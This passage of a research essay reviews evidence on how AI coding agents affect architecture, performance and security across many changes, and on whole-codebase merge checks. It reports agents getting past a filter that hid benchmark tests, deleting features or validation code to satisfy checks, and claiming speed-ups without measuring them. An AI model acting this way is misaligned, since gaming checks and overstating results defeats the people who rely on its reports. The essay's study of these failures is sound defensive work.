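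Ghimire and Damian cite a broader study by Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, which found that more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly coupled code, even when the code worked and the prompts were detailed. This is evidence about the structure agents create, not about how that structure changes afterwards.

Software Improvement Group also reports that half of the code it analysed falls below its recommended architecture rating. The rating combines nine properties of the code and its version history, including how strongly components depend on each other and how widely knowledge of them is spread among developers. The company chose both the formula and the threshold, and it benefits when customers worry about their scores. The figure also provides almost no evidence about AI's effect on architecture, because weak architecture was common long before coding agents existed and the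 company's detector attributes only 1.9% of enterprise production code to AI.

### Established projects that adopt agents

The rise in complexity after projects adopt AI tools does not by itself show architectural drift. The shop's four shortcuts add hardly any branches, and a function with 50 branches can respect every boundary. Larsen and Moghaddam cite earlier research in which about a third of static analysis warnings never occurred alongside an architectural fault.

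One difference-in-differences study looked directly for architectural faults in 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents and 77 similar projects that had not. The tool Arcan counted dependency cycles, oversized packages, hubs that use, and are used by, many other parts, and packages that depend on less stable ones. The data ran from six months before adoption to six months after.

Adopters ended up with 1.1% more faults than expected, with a 95% range from 8% fewer to 11% more. Their code grew by 12.8% more than expected, and faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. That fall doesn't mean that agents improved the architecture, because about the same number of faults was spread over more code.

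This is the best direct evidence so far, and it counts against rapid decay in established projects, but less strongly against slow drift. Projects averaged 333 cycles and fewer than ten of any other fault, so the total could hide an increase in the rarer kinds. Dependencies on less stable packages rose by 5.8%, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this could be chance. Arcan also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, so they dropped out of the study. And because it has no information about the intended design, it could miss a page that reads the database directly.

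Ghimire and Damian checked 7,480 commits against the stated rules that covered the code each commit touched. Five of the 1,728 agent-assisted commits (0.29%) added a forbidden import, compared with nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). With only 14 violations, the difference could easily be due to chance, and they estimate that a reliable test would need about 54,000 commits. Undisclosed AI use in the other commits may also hide part of any difference.

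At either rate, a thousand such commits would add no more than about three violations, so whether violations accumulate depends largely on whether anyone removes them. Only two of the 29 commits that removed forbidden imports were agent-assisted. If agent-assisted commits had removed them at the same rate as other commits, there would have been about seven. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with Harding's complaint that AI-assisted teams add code and neglect upkeep.

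## Performance and security across many changes

Architectural drift mainly affects whoever changes the code, while customers are more likely to notice when a program becomes slow or exposes their data. Either can happen through changes that pass every test. Researchers have found that agents often claim speed-ups without showing that they tested them. They have also found that AI models sometimes remove security checks while revising code, and that agents copy insecure code they find nearby. But there is little direct evidence on whether AI is making whole codebases slower or easier to attack. In one large comparison of real code, AI-written and human-written lines had almost the same rate of high-risk security warnings.

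### How correct code becomes slow

The online shop's staff page lists the latest 1,000 orders, which it gets with a single database query. Someone asks for each customer's loyalty level to appear beside the order. An agent adds a query for the customer's level inside the loop that prints the orders, so it runs once for every order. The page now makes 1,001 queries instead of one. If each lookup takes two milliseconds, the page takes two seconds longer to load.

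The page is correct, so its tests pass. The test database contains only five orders, and an extra ten milliseconds is too little for anyone to notice. The reviewer sees one harmless-looking line and may not know how many orders the loop handles on the live site. A better change would fetch all the loyalty levels in one query before the loop.

Delays like this can add up or multiply. A second lookup in the same loop would add another two seconds. But if a later change built a weekly report by running the order list once for each of the shop's 20 branches, the report would make more than 20,000 queries and spend 40 seconds on loyalty levels, which it may not even show. The developer would only have called an existing function, which is normally good practice. The queries would also keep the database busy, which could slow down pages that nobody changed.

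Testing with different amounts of data exposes this kind of fault. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation tasks, measures run time and memory on workloads of several sizes and counts a difference only if it exceeds the usual variation between runs.

Slowdowns were common before AI wrote much code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Chen and Shang, in which 19.6% of commits to the data-processing system Hadoop and 67.4% of commits to the Java library RxJava introduced at least one significant performance regression. These rates differ too much for a single human baseline to fit every project. Recent studies of agents have mostly looked at changes meant to speed code up, so they don't show how often agents slow code down when adding ordinary features.

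### Whether agents' speed-ups are real

*How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that only 1,221 of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, or 3.6%, were about performance.

Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 GitHub repositories. Repeated calculations and needless data processing caused 44% of the problems, so agents can recognise faults like the one in the order list. But only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark.

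In one of the better-documented fixes, the agent Devin sped up the function that finds free appointment times in the scheduling program Cal.com. Devin reported a drop from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test that failed if the function took longer than two seconds. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, and the project merged the fix about an hour after Devin proposed it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. Even with a one-second limit, if the function takes 70 milliseconds on the test's data, later changes could make it take 14 times as long without failing the test.

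Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged fixes themselves. Eighteen improved performance as claimed, three improved it by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. The sample isn't typical, because every fix in it changed a test, while only 37% of all the fixes did.

Developers were no more likely to merge fixes that came with tests. But the acceptance rate rose with the agent's track record in the repository, from about a third to 70%.

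Human developers are more likely than AI agents to describe validating their performance changes, though they don't always do so. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared 324 agent-written performance changes with 83 human-written ones. Qi and colleagues report that 45.7% of the agents' changes and 63.6% of the human ones described some form of validation. The human changes came from repositories with at least 500 stars and the agents' from repositories with at least 100, so the human developers may have faced stricter reviewers.

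### How well agents optimise code

Models have become much better at speeding up code when asked. The GSO benchmark gives an agent a real project from before a developer sped it up. The agent succeeds if its version is still correct and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speed-up, as Epoch AI explains. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, according to GSO. GSO's *Winter 25 Update* named Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model to reach 25%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 44.1%, or 45 of the 102 tasks, and GPT-5.5 had solved 40.2%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering*. These scores predate the current flagship models, which may do better.

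Scores like these can mislead if the measurement is flawed. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that large speed-ups can come from measurement errors or from shortcuts that work only on the test's data. For example, a program that stored the answers to the test's questions would look extremely fast. A performance expert therefore reviewed the benchmark's suspicious gains.

Optimisation benchmarks make speed the agent's goal and usually give it a slow workload to run. An agent asked to add loyalty levels to an order list gets neither. The benchmark scores suggest that agents could fix much of the slow code in a codebase if somebody scheduled the work, but they don't measure how often agents write slow code.

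### Services that degrade as they run

Some faults appear only after a program has been running for hours, typically because it keeps storing data and never deletes any. Researchers call the result software aging, although Parnas used that term for decline over years of changes.

Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, had the AI platform Bolt write four small web services, checked that they worked, and kept them under heavy load for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four. The paper's abstract reports increased response times, but in the detailed results they rose in two services and fell in the other two. Memory use grew the most, by about 1.5 GB, in a password manager for credit cards, which was one of the two services that got faster.

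That experiment had no human-written code for comparison. A follow-up, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 AI-written programs for 48 hours each, covering the same four services in three programming languages. Memory use rose significantly in 11 of them. The study also tested human-written Python programs similar to three of the services, and all three used up memory faster than the AI-written Python versions.

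| Service | Memory growth, AI-written | Memory growth, human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 3.7 MB per hour | 8.2 MB per hour |
| Process monitor | 2.3 MB per hour | 3.3 MB per hour |
| Availability checker | 2.8 MB per hour | 5.0 MB per hour |

The human-written programs weren't exact equivalents of the AI-written ones. The measurements also covered the whole server, so some of the memory growth may have come from something other than the programs. The growth was slow. Even at 4.4 MB per hour, the highest rate among the 12 AI-written programs, filling the server's 16 GB of memory would take about five months.

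The follow-up is modest evidence that AI-written services are not unusually prone to this problem. But each program came from a single round of generation, so neither experiment shows what happens as agents keep adding features. Santos and colleagues found stored records in the code with no size limit or expiry date, and temporary files that could remain after an error. Each new feature could add another such store, and tests lasting a few seconds would not detect any of them.

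### Why security is more than a count of flaws

Suppose the online shop's accountant needs a monthly file of all orders, with customers' names and addresses. A developer adds an export function to the reports module. The function doesn't check who is calling it, because only a scheduled task on the shop's own server can call it. Two months later, the branch managers want sales charts in a browser, so an agent makes the reports module reachable from the internet. This exposes every function in the module, including the export. Anyone who finds the right URL can now download the customers' names and addresses.

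Both changes were reasonable when somebody approved them, and the diff for the second didn't contain the export function. A scanner that looks for dangerous lines might find none in either change, even though the shop's overall exposure to attack is now much greater. Conversely, removing 50 warnings from a script that never handles outside data might not make the shop much safer.

Liu and colleagues give a real example of code that was harmless when written but could have become dangerous later. In the project hysteria2, GitHub Copilot wrote a line that ran a fixed command through the system shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If a later change had inserted a user's text into the command, an attacker could have run other commands on the machine. A developer removed the risky setting before that happened.

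Permissions and dependencies accumulate in a similar way. The shop's server may get permission to read stock records for one feature, issue refunds for another and delete old accounts for a third. If the shop drops a feature, its permission often stays because nobody is sure what else needs it. An attacker who takes over the server gets all of these permissions. If each outside library independently had a 1% chance of a serious vulnerability in a given year, a program with 20 libraries would have an 18% chance of at least one, and a program with 100 would have a 63% chance. Each library adds at most one percentage point, so a reviewer would have little reason to object to any of them.

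### Security after repeated revision

Two teams have tested what happens when AI models revise the same code many times. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had no known vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 versions. The researchers searched these for flaws by hand and with the analysis tools Clang Static Analyzer, CodeQL and SpotBugs.

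Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to the most vulnerabilities, 158, but requests for efficiency led to the most critical ones. In one case, GPT-4o made a memory function faster by removing the checks that keep a program within its allotted memory. Even requests to improve security introduced 38 vulnerabilities, often because the model replaced standard encryption functions with its own or used them incorrectly.

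The study's headline figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the original programs had none, so the comparison must start from some later round. The programs also became more complex as GPT-4o revised them, and more complex versions had more vulnerabilities, so some of the rise may reflect added code. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds, and the study had no comparison group of people making ten revisions. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o.

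In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise 24 short Python and Java programs, again over ten rounds with four kinds of instruction. The scanner Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the 96 chains of revisions. The researchers then ran 288 chains with three other models and counted only critical and high-severity findings. These increased in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3.

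Those percentages leave out the chains that improved. After revision, the average number of serious findings per program rose by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano but fell by 0.01 with Claude and by 0.13 with DeepSeek.

Chen and colleagues worry more about damage that scanners miss, which they call latent degradation. When they asked for simpler code, a model deleted a function that checked users' input. The database queries were still written safely, so Semgrep reported nothing, but the program had lost a layer of protection. In another case, they asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model's code created a way around the permission checks. To count such cases, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review each program before and after the revisions. They compared seven set-ups, all using GPT-5-Nano.

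| Protection during revision | Chains with more serious Semgrep findings | Chains with more latent security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security instructions | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Model criticises and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Reject changes that fail tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject changes with new Semgrep findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Reject changes that fail either check | 0% | 12.5% |
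| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that scanning made latent damage worse, because the model may have treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted riskier rewrites. I don't think the table shows this. The percentages imply 96 chains per set-up, with latent damage in 12 chains without protection and 20 with scanning, a difference that could be chance. Combining the scan with tests also brought the rate back to 12.5%. The safer conclusion is that scanning stopped the flaws Semgrep has rules for and had no noticeable effect on others.

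SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the team's own system, identifies the functions and checks that protect a program and rejects any revision that removes an essential one. With this protection, it completed only 77% of the requested revisions. A single AI model judged the latent flaws, and some may have been false alarms.

### Insecure code as an example to copy

A coding agent reads the code around its task as well as the code it has to change. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents copy vulnerabilities from that surrounding code. The researchers chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where developers had once made a memory error. They removed the code at each place and had agents write it again, using two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't.

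GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and avoided the known vulnerability in 91% of attempts when there were secure examples elsewhere in the project, and in 42% when the examples were insecure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web service next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighbouring services, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 points across 96 tasks, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Sun and colleagues think agents copy more when they need the existing code to complete the task. The 35-point gap is probably larger than in everyday work, because the researchers chose places where there was a known way to go wrong and very similar code nearby.

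This is the best evidence so far for Farcic's claim that agents reproduce what they find, and it means that fixing an old vulnerability may prevent new ones. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's style, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. A general request for secure code reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

When the researchers asked the agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents found the vulnerability they had copied in 69.9% of cases. A separate review by the same model could therefore remove many of these flaws. If GPT-5.6 Sol caught and fixed 70% of its failures in the projects with insecure examples, its failure rate would drop from 58% to about 17%, still nearly twice its 9% failure rate with secure examples and no review.

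### Worse code or more code

Figures on the security of AI-generated code often lack a human comparison, so they don't show whether people would have done better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two such figures. A security vendor reported that 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests, and a separate study found a known type of weakness in 12.1% of AI-attributed files on GitHub.

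Mao and colleagues used CodeQL to compare AI-written code with similar human-written code from the same repositories. The AI-written code had 10.04 warnings in total per 1,000 lines, compared with 13.56 for the human-written code. Much of that gap came from warnings about unused code, which is seldom dangerous. Without those warnings, the rates would be about 5.6 for AI-written code and 6.6 for human-written code. High-risk warnings were almost equally common, at 0.514 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines respectively. AI-written code had more high-risk warnings than human-written code in C and JavaScript, but fewer in Java and Python. Most of the AI-written code came from chatbots, so results for coding agents may differ.

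Adding code can make a system more exposed even when the rate of high-risk warnings stays the same, because an attacker may need only one real flaw. If the online shop's 200,000 lines have 0.52 high-risk warnings per 1,000 lines, it has 104 in total. If AI helps the team add 60,000 lines at the rate Mao and colleagues found for AI-written code, the total rises to about 135, and the team has 30% more high-risk warnings to investigate.

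AI's share of the blame for that increase depends on what the team would have done without AI. If the team would have built the same features by hand a year later, it would have ended up with about as many warnings. But if AI leads the team to add code it would never have written, including second copies of existing functions, AI is responsible for the extra exposure that code creates.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no discussion, caused no net change in the number of known vulnerabilities. The rest both added and removed vulnerabilities. Even changes meant to improve security can add vulnerabilities. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found the same few weaknesses recurring across 675 security-related pull requests by agents, including path traversal, which lets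 a user reach files outside the intended folder.

At the rate for silent pull requests, only about 15 in every 1,000 would change the count. A reviewer could therefore approve dozens of changes in a row without seeing a new security problem, even if AI-written commits introduce more problems than they fix overall, as Liu and colleagues found. A count like this could also leave out the shop's exposed customer list, because the two changes that caused it may not contain any line that a scanner would flag.

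## Whole-codebase checks that run on every change

A whole-codebase check could have stopped the online shop from exposing its customer list. It would have had to combine the change with the rest of the code, list every function now reachable from the internet, and find the export function that doesn't verify who is calling it.

Any global property that a tool can measure can become a condition for merging in the same way. The tool measures the codebase as it would be after the merge and compares the result with a reference that stays fixed from one change to the next, such as a written rule, a list of known faults or an earlier release. If the check compared each version only with the one before it, it could pass many small losses that add up to a large one.

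| Method | What the team stores | What the tool computes | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Existing violations of a rule, as a list or a count | All violations in the merged code | A violation that isn't on the list, or a higher count |
| Cumulative budget | A reference version and a limit | Total change in speed, size or complexity since that version | A total above the limit |
| Dependency rules | Allowed or forbidden links between modules | Every link in the merged code | A link that breaks a rule |
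| Reflexion model | A sketch of the intended design, and a map from files to its parts | Links between those parts | A link that the sketch doesn't show |
| Repository search | An index of existing functions | The closest match to each new function | A second version of an existing function |
| Accumulated tests | The tests from all earlier changes | Their results on the merged code | A change that makes any of them fail |

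### Gates that judge only new code

Many teams already set automatic conditions for merging a change, but only on the new code. SonarQube, the tool that measured complexity in the Cursor study, calls this set of conditions a quality gate. Sonar's *Understanding quality gates* lists four conditions in the default gate. A change must introduce no new issues, somebody must review any new code that the tool flags as security-sensitive, tests must cover at least 80% of the new code, and no more than 3% of the new code may be duplicated. A team can add conditions on the whole codebase, but SonarQube doesn't apply them to pull requests.

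These conditions let a team with an untidy codebase start using the tool without cleaning up first. But none of the four limits how slow, large or complex the whole program can become. A condition on new code also can't reject a change for leaving refactoring undone, and it may miss a change that makes old code dangerous, as the shop's sales charts did.

By default, SonarQube also ignores the duplication condition when a change has fewer than 20 new lines, because one minor fault would count too heavily in so small a change. A hundred changes could therefore each paste in 19 copied lines, adding 1,900 duplicated lines. SonarQube may detect them later on the main branch, where a team can define new code as everything since the last release, but by then the team has already merged them.

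Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* describes a newer gate for code that agents write. It adds a condition on risky outside libraries but allows minor maintainability issues that the default gate would reject. All six of its conditions apply only to new code, whereas the gate it replaced also set minimum security and reliability ratings for the whole codebase, according to Sonar's *Quality gates*.

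### Ratchets

A ratchet also lets a team start with untidy code, but it covers the whole codebase. It records the current level of a measure and rejects any change that worsens that level. If the shop's interface already reads the database directly in 12 places, those 12 can stay, but a thirteenth fails the check. Teams can therefore enforce a rule that their code already breaks, such as many of the rules Ghimire and Damian checked.

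The data-processing system Apache Flink uses a ratchet for its architecture rules. Its *flink-architecture-tests* explains that a file in the repository lists the existing violations of each rule, and a test compares the code with that list. The test fails if a developer adds a violation. It also fails if a developer fixes an old one, until they commit the shortened list, so that the violation can't return unnoticed. If a developer has to add a violation, they can turn on a setting that records it, and the addition to the list then appears in the diff.

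Imbue's *ratchets* describes a tool that stores a count for each rule and each part of the codebase. A developer who raises a count has to justify the increase in the commit message. Counts are easier to maintain than lists, but a developer could remove a harmless database read from the shop's help page and add a dangerous one to checkout, and the count would stay at 12.

Ratchets work well for faults that a team wants to eliminate, but badly for quantities that have to grow. A ratchet on total complexity, for example, would reject almost every new feature. Ratchets also work badly for noisy measurements such as speed, because one lucky fast run could set a record that no later version can match.

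### Cumulative budgets and who repairs the loss

A team can instead limit the total change in speed, size or complexity since a fixed version. In the earlier example, each change slowed the shop by 0.5%, so none of the 200 changes triggered an alarm set at 2% per change. Suppose the team now allows a total slowdown of 5% since the last release. After nine changes, the shop is 4.6% slower than the release (1.005⁹ ≈ 1.046). The tenth would make it 5.1% slower, so the check rejects it.

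The developer who makes the tenth change has done nothing worse than the previous nine, who used up almost the entire budget, and the change may be an urgent fix. Making this developer recover the full 5% would be unfair and probably inefficient, because the other nine know their own code better. The developer could instead recover about 0.1%, just enough to get under the limit, but that leaves no room for the eleventh. Once a budget is used up, every later change has to offset whatever it adds.

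A team can reduce this problem by acting before the budget runs out. A warning at 2.5% would appear at the fifth change, while the team still had time to assign someone to recover the lost speed. The team could also record how much each change slowed the program and ask the developers responsible for the largest slowdowns to fix them. Recording individual slowdowns requires precise measurement. If timings vary by about 1% from run to run, the team needs around 100 runs of each version to measure a 0.5% slowdown reliably. With a 20-second speed test, that takes 33 minutes per version.

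The team also has to choose when to reset the reference. If every release resets it and then slows the program by the full 5% allowed, the program is 63% slower after ten releases. A second, looser limit against a much older version would prevent this. The team should store the old program as well as its timing, so that it can run both versions on the same machine.

Size and complexity budgets have to allow for useful growth. A team can set them for each module, for example by letting the reports module grow by 2,000 lines before the next release. It can also limit a ratio, such as structural erosion, which doesn't automatically rise as the codebase grows. But adding simple code lowers erosion even if the worst function is unchanged.

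### Rules and sketches of the intended design

A fitness function is software engineers' term for an automated test of an architectural property. Dependency rules are the most common kind. The shop's one written rule didn't catch pricing's use of the checkout page's rounding function. A rule that lists the allowed dependencies and rejects all others would catch it.

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, describe a fuller comparison between a design and its code. An engineer sketches the parts of the system as boxes, with an arrow for each expected link. A tool extracts the actual links from the source code, such as every call from one function to another. The engineer then writes text patterns that assign files to boxes, and the tool sorts the arrows into three sets:

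convergences = arrows in both the sketch and the code

divergences = arrows in the code only

absences = arrows in the sketch only

The sketch of the shop has one arrow from checkout to pricing and another from pricing to the data layer. After the four shortcuts, the code still has both, but it also has two divergences, one from checkout to the data layer and one from pricing back to checkout. The tool prints the number of links on each arrow, so the fourth shortcut also shows up, raising the count from checkout to the data layer from one to two.

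A developer who knew Unix well tried the method on NetBSD, an operating system with 250,000 lines of code. The developer needed only seven patterns to map the files of interest, and the comparison took 20 seconds. It revealed unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, which moves memory to and from disk. On inspection, these calls were part of a deliberate optimisation, so a divergence can mean that the sketch is wrong.

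An engineer at Microsoft used the method on Excel several times a day for four weeks. Excel had more than a million lines of code, and the map grew to almost 1,000 patterns. An early version of the tool took 40 minutes per comparison. Murphy and colleagues cut this to a minute or two, fast enough to check every change, by storing matches the tool had already made.

Reflexion models were designed to help engineers understand a system and plan changes to it. To use one as a merge condition, a team would have to freeze the existing divergences, as Flink does with its violations, and reject new ones. It would also have to reject files that no pattern covers, because code that an agent puts in a new folder would otherwise escape the check.

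### Existing functions and old tests

A second discount function in the shop could obey every dependency rule, so catching it requires searching the whole repository for an equivalent before the team accepts it. A tool can index an embedding (the kind of numerical summary that Huang and colleagues used to measure duplication) of every existing function and look up the closest matches to each new one. The author then has to call the existing function or explain why the shop needs both. Showing agents the match may not be enough, since the agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment opened nearly all the relevant functions and still rewrote many of them.

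False matches make this check hard to automate fully. If the shop has 8,000 functions and the tool wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 10,000, a new function has a 55% chance of at least one false match. The search is therefore better for choosing candidates than for rejecting changes. A reviewer or an AI model can compare the candidates. A program can also run both functions on the same inputs, which can show that they differ but can't prove that they're equivalent.

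Rerunning the tests from all earlier changes is the most familiar whole-codebase check. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents did clearly worse when they inherited code that already failed earlier tests, so this check probably prevents more trouble for later agents than any other in the table. But it protects only behaviour that somebody has tested. Of the 300 human-made changes in the experiment's benchmark, 108 came with no tests or with tests that couldn't distinguish the new behaviour from the old, so the researchers had to write their own.

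A change can also break an old test for a good reason. If the shop raises its student discount from 10% to 15%, the test that expects a price of 90 euros should fail. Pan and colleagues retired tests when a developer had deliberately changed the behaviour those tests checked. A team needs a similar procedure, in which somebody other than the agent approves the change to the test.

### Trials with coding agents

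In several trials published in 2026, agents received rules or measurements of this kind while they worked. Their code followed the rules better in most of the trials, and they did not clearly solve fewer tasks in any of them.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used AI models to turn projects' written guidance into 788 automatic checks on commands, code patterns and dependencies. An agent using GPT-5.2 then worked on 300 issues from 12 Python projects. It worked from written instructions alone, from instructions plus comments from an AI reviewer, or from instructions plus the automatic checks.

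| Guidance | Final code broke no rule | Issues solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 185 seconds |
| AI reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% | 379 seconds |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 240 seconds |

The 88.3% overstates how well the checks work, because the same checks corrected the agent's work in up to five rounds and then scored it. The reviewer's 50.3% is doubtful because the paper reports identical figures for that group under two supposedly different measures. The share of issues solved is better evidence because it comes from separate tests. It was 4.3 points higher than with instructions alone, a gain unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), so the rules at least didn't hinder the agent.

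*CodeSpec* (2026) turns the planned path of a new feature through the code into a test. The test runs on the updated repository and reports missing functions, broken links and interrupted data flows. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) reports that agents with these executable specifications had a pass rate of 71.8% on complex tasks, compared with 43.8% for agents with textual ones. The specifications check that a new feature connects to the right parts of the code, so the result is weaker evidence that they protect the rest of the codebase.

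In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project's own rules, for example by importing a web page's code into the data layer or adding a command without its required test. Agents using three Claude models either reviewed the changes unaided or received reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that had access to the rules. The reports gave each violation's location and the goal of the repair, but no solution. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent repaired every defect, kept the feature and left code that compiled, with the average cost per change in brackets.

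| Model | Alone | Reports only | Reports and a deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% ($0.18) | 54% ($0.37) | 69% ($0.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% ($0.06) | 70% ($0.14) | 90% ($0.17) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% ($0.91) | 85% ($1.22) | 93% ($1.73) |

The deletion check warns an agent that has removed a file the pull request was meant to add. It matters because agents often removed a defect by deleting the feature that contained it. Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when working alone, in 17 with reports only and in none with the deletion check. To satisfy a layering rule, some agents got around the check by deleting a function that validated data but keeping its file.

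The cost per change roughly doubled or tripled, but so did the number of sound repairs. Each sound repair cost about 61 cents with Haiku, down from 70, and about 19 cents with Sonnet, up from 13. These figures exclude the checker's licence fee. Comments from GitHub Copilot's code reviewer, which had no prepared list of the rules, helped much less. With those comments, Haiku made sound repairs in 32% of runs and Sonnet in 46%.

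Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure and says so in the paper. The comparison also favours the checker because its makers had configured it with the types of rule that the planted defects broke, and because agents that received reports could make a second attempt. Nine free analysis tools without project rules found only eight of the 31 defects. The trial is good evidence that agents can repair violations once a tool reports them, but it doesn't show how often a real team's rules would cover the violations that matter.

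*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested giving agents measurements instead of rules. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A comparison group received equally frequent reminders to write maintainable code but no measurements, which separates the effect of the measurements from the effect of prompting alone. The table shows the effect on structural erosion when agents extended their own programs in SlopCodeBench or rebuilt Python libraries in another benchmark, Commit0.

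| Model | SlopCodeBench, reminders only | Change with measurements | Commit0, reminders only | Change with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.311 | −0.266 |

Measurements almost eliminated erosion in SlopCodeBench, but erosion counts only functions with a complexity above 10, so agents that obeyed the limit of 6 automatically had none. Measurements added little for Haiku because the reminders had already cut its erosion by 0.383. In a third benchmark, where agents updated established projects, measurements lowered erosion by only about 0.4 percentage points from 33%, since most of the code was old.

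Chapados and colleagues also checked whether agents had simplified the code or just split it up. They moved the code of every helper function with a single caller back into that caller. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8% to 18% of the improvement in SlopCodeBench remained. But the total number of branches had fallen by 14% to 21%, so the agents had done some simplification. Splitting code can also help readers, and a manual review found that 17 of the 20 largest improvements by DeepSeek and GLM had divided it into parts with a clear purpose.

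On SlopCodeBench, agents that received test-coverage reports as well as reminders passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than agents with reminders only (95% range from 3.6 fewer to 0.1 more). The loss was significant in two other analyses of the same data, so the reports probably reduce task success slightly on that benchmark. The gains of about three points on the other two benchmarks could be due to chance. None of the four models was a flagship, and no program was large enough to show whether simpler code makes the hundredth change easier.

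### False alarms, costs and loopholes

Enforcing a rule multiplies the effect of any mistake in it. People reviewed a sample of the violations that Sharma's checks found in existing code, and about 17% were false alarms. If that rate held for all 5,435 reported violations, more than 900 were false alarms. An agent that tries to fix every reported violation will edit sound code. The article *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* suggests telling agents to use their judgement and letting them suppress a warning when it doesn't apply. A team that does this could use a ratchet to keep the number of suppressions from rising.

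A checker that misses errors can also do harm if an agent treats its report as complete. One of Wynter's planted defects broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. Without the report, Haiku repaired all four calls in each of five runs. With the report, it repaired only the listed call in four of five runs.

The amount of computation a check needs depends on what it measures. Complexity needs little because a tool can store each file's score and recalculate it only when the file changes. In the trial by Chapados and colleagues, the reports made up about 1% or less of the tokens that agents processed. Rerunning the agents' tests after every turn to measure coverage added less than 1% to the models' running time on Commit0 but 33% to 44% on SlopCodeBench, where the test suites were slow. A large company's full test suite can take hours, so teams often run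 part of it before the merge and the rest afterwards, which means some failures appear too late to block the change.

Simultaneous changes create another gap. Suppose eight changes have made the shop 4.1% slower and two more arrive together. The check tests each one separately on the current code, finds a total slowdown of 4.6% and passes both. Once the team merges them, the shop is 5.1% slower and over budget. Two agents could also write the same rounding function at the same time, and neither agent's search would find the other's version. Stored counts can also go wrong. If the limit is 20 violations and two changes each remove one, both will lower the stored number to 19. The code then has 18 violations, so somebody can add one unnoticed.

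A merge queue solves these problems by ordering approved changes and testing each on top of those ahead of it. If the checks take 30 minutes and run on one change at a time, the team can merge at most 48 changes a day. The queue can test several changes in parallel by assuming the earlier ones will pass, but when one fails, it has to retest everything behind it.

Agents may also look for ways around a check. During the Commit0 runs, a filter blocked certain words in file paths to keep agents away from the hidden tests, but agents routinely got past it by assembling the paths from pieces. If an agent can edit the list of known violations, the budget or the old tests, it could pass a check by changing those instead of the code. In Wynter's trial, the agents could read the projects' rule files but not edit them. A team can also require a person to approve any change to such files.

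Even an honest effort to satisfy one measure can make another worse. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents only test coverage reports, erosion in SlopCodeBench rose by 0.057 on average. Some damage has no measure, such as the use of an empty string to represent a missing access token in CCMenu.

An AI model that judges the code against written design principles can find some of these faults. Canedo scored agents' programs with both an automatic rule checker and an AI judge, and their scores correlated only weakly (0.21), partly because each caught violations the other missed. But an AI judge's mistakes can be harder to predict than a rule's, so Sharma's system lets its AI judge issue warnings but not block a change.

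## Trend monitoring, periodic audits and scheduled cleanup

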